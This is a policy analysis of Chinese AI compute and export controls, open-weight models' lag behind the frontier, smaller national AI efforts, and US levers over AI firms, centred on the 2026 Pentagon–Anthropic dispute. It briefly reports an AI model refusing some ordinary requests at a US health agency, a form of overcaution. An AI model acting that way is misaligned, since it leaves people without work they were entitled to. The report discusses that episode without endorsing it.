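Public money reaches these companies mostly as investment. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman estimate that Chinese government venture funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year on average. In 2024 the state opened a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), and in January 2025 it opened an AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Both will spend over several years. The chip fund holds less than a tenth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet planned to spend in 2026.

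The Chinese state also influences electricity prices, chip purchases and product releases. According to the Financial Times, some local governments cut power bills by up to half in 2025 for data centres that used Chinese chips. Regulators told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and told data centres with state funding to use Chinese ones. Companies must register a chatbot and pass a security review before offering it to the public.

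These policies can conflict. Chinese officials want a domestic chip industry, but AI companies want the best chips they can get today. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had urged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

### What export controls have done to China's compute

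The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI compute installed since that year has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's supply. The five American laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the whole of China probably had less than half as much for all uses.

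Spending on compute gives a rough idea of how individual Chinese developers compare with American ones. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, so the two companies together spent less than $700 million.

Epoch AI estimates that, despite the export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some probably went through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. According to the investment firm Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, the controls tightened on 31 May 2026, and American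 exporters now need a licence to sell to any buyer with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. The rule covers new purchases, but it wouldn't by itself stop a Chinese company from renting chips that somebody else owns.

China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That comes to about 2,100 watts and $79,000 per H100e. GB200s need about 830 watts per H100e, and the 100,000-chip GB200 clusters priced earlier cost $28,000 to $43,000 per H100e. Huawei can build large sites, but it pays roughly twice as much for the same computing power and needs two and a half times the electricity.

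Memory is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory beside them to supply data quickly enough, and export controls also cover this memory. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

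The software for Chinese chips is also a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

American policy could quickly increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain computing power it couldn't make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the sale would add three million H100e and roughly double the country's total as estimated by ChinaTalk.

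### How followers stay close with less compute

A comparison from Epoch AI shows that a developer close behind the leaders can use far less compute than they do. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released five and a half months earlier, used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much. Kimi scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 scored 150. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and could be far off, but Kimi also narrowly beat xAI's Grok 4, which used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi.

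Part of the saving comes from better methods that Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek found a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, which cuts the memory it needs to answer. It also simplified the training of reasoning models. Its method has the model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need the second large model that the older method used to estimate how good an answer should be. Other companies can use these methods immediately, and Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 models closely on DeepSeek's. Open weights also help, because engineers can examine a competitor's model directly instead of guessing how it works.

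Distillation gives followers access to the results of research that the leaders keep secret. The follower writes a large number of questions, collects a stronger model's answers through its API, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. A model also needs to practise on many kinds of task and learn from its own mistakes, and the follower has to build that training itself.

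Staff also cost less in China. Junior researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese company can therefore employ more people for the same money, but the lower pay gives its best researchers a reason to leave for America.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open models and Chinese models lag behind the frontier by nearly the same amount. China's closed models don't seem to be ahead of its open ones. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6.

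Epoch AI compares models on its general index. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. CAISI combines tests of programming, science, mathematics and hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer one for cyber abilities.

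| Measured by | Model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best open-weight models | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General mix | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General mix | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

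The four-month average probably makes open models look closer than they are. It measures how long ago a closed model reached the best open model's current score. Over the same period, open models were 8 points behind, which is almost seven months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The two estimates can differ when the leading models have just made a big jump. An agency waiting for an open model as good as today's best closed one should plan on about seven months.

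Public tests also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare for them. On a public test of fixing software, CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On a private test, where models had to rewrite a program in another language, GLM scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* reaches a similar conclusion from several private benchmarks and estimates that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It warns that tests can also overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

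AISI found that the cyber gap between open and leading models, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, has been narrowing. But the smallest gap it measured, four months, comes from the short tasks. In the simulated networks, where a model has to follow a plan over many steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The leading models also made some of their largest jumps in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps on the same schedule.

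In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that users of Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, preferred Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages. About a week later, British and American government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both results can be right, since building a pleasing web page is much easier than building a working attack. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess, and thought that distillation had made its benchmark scores better than its practical work.

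### Why following may not turn into leading

The methods that let Chinese companies keep up mostly stop working once the companies catch up, because they can't distil a model or copy a discovery that doesn't exist yet. To get ahead, a company would have to develop better methods than the leaders, with far less compute for testing them. Epoch AI found that Zhipu and MiniMax already use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. Even a company that learned a rival's secret on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

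Low revenue is another handicap for China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Low prices attract customers, but they leave less money for the next generation of chips. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap between China and the United States may be widening.

China has a better chance of competing in the longer term. It can generate plenty of electricity, its universities produce large numbers of engineers, and its chip industry may eventually solve the memory problem. Researchers in Hangzhou could find a new method that needs little compute as easily as researchers in San Francisco. But Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and the chip figures support that. Automated research, which favours the companies with the most chips, could even widen it.

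### Five efforts outside the two leaders

Developers outside the United States and China mostly trail Chinese developers. The table uses the graduate-level science test on which DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% in January 2025. Developers reported their own scores, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Effort | Money | Chips | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Private: €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | 3,000 H200s for Mistral Large 3 | Magistral Medium 1.2 (September 2025) | About 76% |
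| South Korea's model competition | About 530 billion won ($380 million) of public support | 768 B200s for each team in the second round | LG's K-EXAONE (late 2025) | About 79% |
| United Arab Emirates | $300 million pledged for the Falcon models alone | Up to 4,096 A100s for Falcon 180B | K2 Think (September 2025) | About 71% |
| India's support for Sarvam | Part of a $1.25 billion national programme | 4,096 H100s for about six months | Sarvam 105B (February 2026) | About 79% |
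| Switzerland's public institutions | About 20 million francs, plus a public supercomputer | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Apertus 70B (September 2025) | About 70% on an easier general-knowledge test |

DeepSeek had reported 81% by May 2025, and in 2026 CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. Several developers in the table have since released newer models, but none had joined the leaders by November 2026.

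The European Union is putting most of its money into data centres instead of a model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan as of November 2025, which was to build five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, with more than €20 billion of commitments. That is about €4 billion ($4.6 billion) per site, enough to buy only about half of the planned chips at the 2025 prices given earlier for clusters of that size, unless companies added a lot more. A site begun at the end of 2026 would probably open in 2028 or later.

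Mistral is the European company most likely to use such a site well, because it already has a team that can train large models. It also raised €1.7 billion faster than any public programme could have approved it. Of that, €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. But the whole sum would have paid for less than five weeks of Anthropic's compute in the spring of 2026. Mistral sells mainly to governments and companies that want a European supplier and can accept a model some way behind the best.

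In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams for a contest to build AI models from scratch, and promised to drop the weakest about every six months. In January 2026 the judges removed Naver, the country's biggest internet company, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The contest gives Korea several experienced teams at modest cost, but the state has few chips. A team's 768 B200s equal about 1,700 H100e, a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A separate national project planned for 2027, with 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, would provide perhaps fifty times as much computing power as one team has.

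The UAE has money and electricity but depends on the United States for chips. Its Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used about the same amount for R1 sixteen months later and got a far better model. A state-founded AI university and the company G42 built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, though the university has since trained its own base model. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed K2 Think's mathematics scores, partly because some test problems had been in its training data. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, the equivalent of roughly 89,000 H100s. American licences therefore limit what the UAE can train at home. War in the Gulf is another risk. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction.

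The Indian government helps companies rent chips cheaply rather than running its own laboratory. Its national programme offers about 38,000 chips to start-ups, universities and government projects, and Sarvam got one of the largest shares. Sarvam adapted its earlier model from one of Mistral's, and critics asked why India was paying for it. The company trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch and concentrated on Indian languages, which foreign developers have less reason to support well. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because Sarvam can be the best in the world at Indian languages without matching OpenAI's compute.

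Apertus is the best test of what public institutions can do by themselves. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and published the data, the code and the weights. Training took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5 took. But Kimi K2.5, released four months later, was near the frontier, while Apertus did worse on general knowledge than GPT-4 had in 2023.

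Several choices explain the difference. Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, which is a less efficient use of computing than Kimi's mixture of experts. Its builders did much less of the post-training that makes models good at reasoning. They also left out material from websites whose owners objected, even when an older copy was available. A hospital or a regulator may value that care more than a high score, since it can check exactly what went into the model. But the comparison shows that a government can pay for enough computing and still be well behind a company that uses it more effectively.

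### Pooling resources among countries

Countries that can't compete alone might do so together. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy experts, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", which are countries with strengths in AI but too few resources to reach the frontier separately. They argue that the cost of training is worth sharing because it stays the same whether ten million or a billion people use the model. The cost of running a model rises as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own use.

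They compare four ways for such a country to get advanced AI:

- It can buy access to closed models, but the supplier may restrict or withdraw it.
- It can adopt open models, which are older and may stop appearing.
- It can support a national champion, at high cost and probably behind the frontier.
- It can join a partnership, which they think could reach the frontier at a price its members can afford.

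The partnership would pool computing, staff and expensive data such as expert labels. Researchers would work together at a few main sites, and managers could make decisions without waiting for every member to agree. Abecassis and colleagues also want the partnership to concentrate on new methods and on reliability, where the partners wouldn't have to match the leaders' scale.

The claim about staff overstates how many researchers are available. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from a country other than the United States or China. That count includes people who left Canada or India decades ago and now work in California. Many of the most cited scientists have also never managed a frontier training run. A partnership could afford the salaries, and some researchers would like to go home, but it can't treat them as already available.

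The five gigafactories would provide most of the computing. Their 500,000 chips would equal about 1.3 million H100e if they were GB200s, or about 4.5 million if they were Vera Rubins, at roughly nine H100s each. South Korea's new chips and Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, would add only about 115,000. OpenAI may have between 14.5 million and 28 million H100e at the end of 2027. If every site opened on time and were used for nothing else, the partnership would have between a twentieth and a third of OpenAI's compute.

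That is enough to follow the leading developers, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done with less. In the best case, with the newest chips and no customers to serve, the partnership might even have more than half as much computing power as OpenAI can spare for research. But the existing budget wouldn't cover that. Argonne wants at least $6 billion of private money for a single site with 100,000 Rubin chips. Five such sites would therefore cost at least $30 billion, and the EU's €20 billion is only about $23 billion.

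Funding is more a political obstacle than an economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce more than $30 trillion a year, and matching the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would take less than 0.2% of that. The partners could compete at the frontier if they treated the project like a major defence programme and kept raising its budget as the leading developers raised theirs.

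Even a well-funded international project would have difficulty moving quickly enough. CERN, the European physics laboratory that supporters of such projects often cite, was quick by international standards, but its first accelerator started four years after governments signed the convention in 1953. Even if the leaders' compute only tripled each year, it would grow 81-fold in four years. ITER, the international fusion reactor, has taken much longer than CERN did. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and don't expect research to begin until the 2030s.

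The partners would also need American permission, because the plan relies on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. Partners hoping to avoid depending on American models would still depend on American hardware for years. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including Switzerland, India and several EU members. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect, but a later administration could bring it back.

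Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, avoids that problem by including the United States. He imagines a project like the F-35 fighter, which America leads and allies help pay for in exchange for aircraft. He ranks three kinds of project on seven properties. An American-led alliance comes last on feasibility but first on five others: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. A national project is the most secure, because a single state can impose strict vetting, but it comes last on racing, peace and misuse. Private companies are the most feasible, since they already exist, but they come last on legitimacy, security and safety.

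The other six advantages depend on feasibility, because a project that never starts can't be safe or peaceful. Adding up the ranks, which gives the alliance an easy win, ignores this. The rankings are also Belfield's own judgments, as he makes clear. His case for the alliance is strongest if the cost keeps rising. He expects a data centre for the largest training run of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars, which even the richest companies would find frightening. In 2026, though, four companies planned to spend $725 billion in one year, so they don't yet need allied governments' money.

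Belfield considers a project without the United States a second-best option, useful mainly as a threat. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. If those countries kept their products for their own project, an American one would suffer. But the threat isn't very credible, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and the suppliers would lose their biggest customers. The leverage is better used to negotiate guaranteed access to American models than to replace them.

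### The case for settling for access

Most countries import aircraft, medicines and computer chips, and they could import AI too. A tax office or a hospital mainly needs a model that is good enough and will stay available. The first requirement is getting easier to meet. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Such models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

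Abecassis and colleagues reply that access can disappear. Outside AI, for example, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025 after the EU sanctioned it, and restored them only after Nayara went to court. Abecassis and colleagues also expect governments to stop companies from publishing open models once these become dangerous enough. Concern about that danger has grown since they wrote. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

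If new releases were banned, countries would still have their existing copies, and a ministry could keep running its model for as long as it had chips. But the model would fall further behind the frontier every month, so a country would be most exposed in cyber security and intelligence, and much less in ordinary administration.

For most governments, a mix of precautions is sensible. They can buy from at least two suppliers in different countries, keep a tested open-weight model on machines they control, and write software that can switch between models. They need enough chips at home to run essential services, which would cost far less than a training cluster, and staff who can test and adapt what others build. A country with a special need, such as an unusual language or laws about medical data, can also train a small model for it.

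Training a general-purpose model makes sense as insurance on top of that. South Korea's contest costs about $380 million and leaves the country with engineers who have trained large models. If foreign suppliers withdrew, those engineers could keep improving the last open model, while a country without them could only keep using it as it was. Larger states may find that worth the price even if their models never come near the frontier.

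## Judging how far a government can direct firms it cannot replace

A government that can't build a frontier model can still try to direct a company that can. The table lists the means available to the United States, from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What the law allows | What the government gets | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Agencies set conditions and choose their suppliers | The uses a supplier agrees to | A sale on terms the supplier rejects |
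| Testing before release | Voluntary agreements, unless Congress requires tests | Warning of what a model can do | A better or safer next model |
| Security rules | Conditions on secret work, and export controls | Weights that are harder to steal | Staff who accept vetting |
| Exclusion from contracts | Removal of risky suppliers from government systems | Protection from a supplier it distrusts | The supplier's cooperation |
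| Orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Priority for defence contracts | Earlier access to products and chips | Employees' work, and perhaps new products |
| Shareholdings | Purchases that Congress funds, or shares a company gives up | Income, votes and sometimes a veto | Control, if the stake is small |
| Seizure | Possession with authority from Congress, and compensation | Buildings, chips and weights | Researchers who stay |

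### From purchasing terms to seizure

A customer's influence over a company depends on how much the company wants the customer's money. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Even the full amount would have been about 0.2% of the company's revenue at the rate it reached in the second quarter of 2026.

No federal law requires developers to let the government test a general-purpose model before release, so testing depends on the companies' consent. President Biden moved partway towards compulsory testing in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Testing suits a government with few experts, as Britain's AI Security Institute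 shows. But unless the law also lets officials block a release, a company can still release a model that does badly in testing.

The government can make strict security a condition of secret work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the department. Export law goes further, because the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company shares certain technology with foreign nationals, even inside the United States. Applying this requirement strictly to frontier models would shut out many of the foreign researchers who train them.

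The DPA, a 1950 law, lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years. The law would be most useful for getting compute. An order giving the government a tenth of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have provided about 174,000 H100e, one and a half times as much as the five national laboratory machines running in November 2026. The order could go to the cloud companies that own the chips, so OpenAI's staff wouldn't need to cooperate.

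It is much less clear whether the DPA can make a company change its product or drop its terms of use. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual limits is a different product, and the government could reply that the department can override the exception. The DPA clearly excludes employment contracts from the orders the president can prioritise, so an engineer who dislikes a compulsory order can resign.

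The government can also become a part-owner. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies it had already promised, and got no seat on the board. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company would give the government more control than a small ordinary stake. But US Steel's Japanese buyer agreed to one because it needed the government's approval for the purchase, and an AI company would need a similarly strong reason to agree.

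Seizure is the most drastic option. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The DPA's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. An old section of the military draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and applying it to an AI laboratory would almost certainly end up in court. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes.

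A seized laboratory would start losing value immediately. The government would have the current model's weights, but competitors would soon overtake the model if nobody improved it. When the US government took over the railways in 1917, it kept the tracks, and most railwaymen had few other employers who needed their skills. Frontier engineers have several other potential employers, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

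### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested several of these powers. Anthropic's contract terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms, and it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

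In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, extending the demand to other suppliers.

Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by claiming that Claude wasn't reliable enough to decide whom to kill, given the consequences of a mistake. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to monitor people in ways lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

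The Pentagon replied that it already had to obey the law and shouldn't also need a company's permission. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic was worried about, and added that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, testified that Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military software keeping control over lawful uses.

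Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance, because a developer knows a lot about when its model fails, and both sides could test what it says about those failures. Whether surveillance law is out of date is a political question, and Anthropic has no special authority to answer it. It can still decline to sell its model for surveillance, as the Pentagon's supporters concede. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the short run, but it would also have established that a supplier could set them.

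### The DPA threat and the designation

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation would have treated it as a danger. The Pentagon could reasonably need a product and distrust its maker, but forcing the maker to keep supplying it would then be an odd solution.

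Hegseth never used the DPA, so nobody knows what a court would have allowed. At most, using it could quickly have cancelled the two contractual limits on a model the Pentagon already had. If Claude still refused some requests because of its training, Anthropic's engineers would have had to train a new version, and the company could have argued that the new version was a product it didn't supply.

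Amodei publicly rejected the demand on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

If the courts had let Hegseth's ban stand, it might have harmed Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon's contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing and also work for the military. Read literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between their military business and one of their largest customers. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government offered no evidence to contradict this. An independent AI company that rents its chips is exposed to this kind of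 pressure in a way that Google isn't.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here". But the deal failed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, DC. The table draws on the California ruling and two accounts of the Washington ruling: Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

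| | California district court, 27 August | DC appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
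| Milder alternatives | No evidence that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon showed that none would do |
| Skipped procedures | Harmful error | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation and wider ban struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

The judges in both cases considered the same two incidents. In one, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The judges in Washington, however, thought these incidents made it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail in combat and cause deaths.

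The Pentagon changed its technical argument during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that new versions go through the Pentagon's own security tests. The government then cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found this unconvincing and pointed out that officials had prepared their justification only after Hegseth announced the result. The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

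That reasoning could apply to any developer, since every frontier model is hard to predict and every developer controls its training. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented, reading FASCSA as requiring malicious intent, like the other law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the majority may have turned a law associated with hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against American companies whose terms get in the government's way.

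Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company could promise a safe product if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it excluded, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. As of 20 November there was no sign of a decision.

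For now, the Pentagon can remove Anthropic from its supply chain, but it can't order military contractors to stop all business with the company. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing. Both sides agree that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to do so.

### Moving the classified work

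Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September 2026. He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir had moved its Maven work months earlier. Michael claimed that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success.

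The Pentagon hasn't publicly confirmed that it finished on time. When CNBC asked on 20 November whether it still used Claude, Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which doesn't rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go beyond the two limits that ended the talks.

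The move away from Claude took at least six months, even though the president had ordered it and suitable replacements existed. During that time, the military used Claude in the Iran war. A government can therefore replace a supplier, but slowly, and if it starts only after a dispute, it will have to keep using the supplier's product after calling it dangerous.

### Who depends on whom

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic because it had let its classified work rely on one model. Michael called this a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier could fall behind the frontier. Several suppliers protect it against losing one, but if OpenAI, Google and xAI all adopted Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them, use an older open-weight model, or try to force a company to comply.

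Executives who want military work have to consider whether their engineers will accept it. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were backing a competitor against a customer of their own employers. Google left Project Maven in 2019 after thousands of its employees objected.

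Anthropic can manage without the Pentagon's money. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, while still excluded from military contracts. It would find it much harder to manage without the government's tolerance, because its customers include defence contractors, its suppliers work for the military, and new data centres need permits and power connections. The government has many ways to hurt a frontier company, but most of them would also damage the American industry it wants to lead the world.

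The government's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, shows the same conflict. After calling Anthropic a risk, officials discussed working with it on the model, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. The Pentagon could answer that occasional refusals are more acceptable in software that finds flaws than in software used to fight a war. Even so, officials evidently found it hard to give up the best available tool over terms they disliked.

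### Steps towards a larger state role in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to heavy regulation of AI, but it has since expanded the government's role. A June order introduced government review of new models before release. The review is voluntary, so a company that is in a hurry or has something to hide can skip it.

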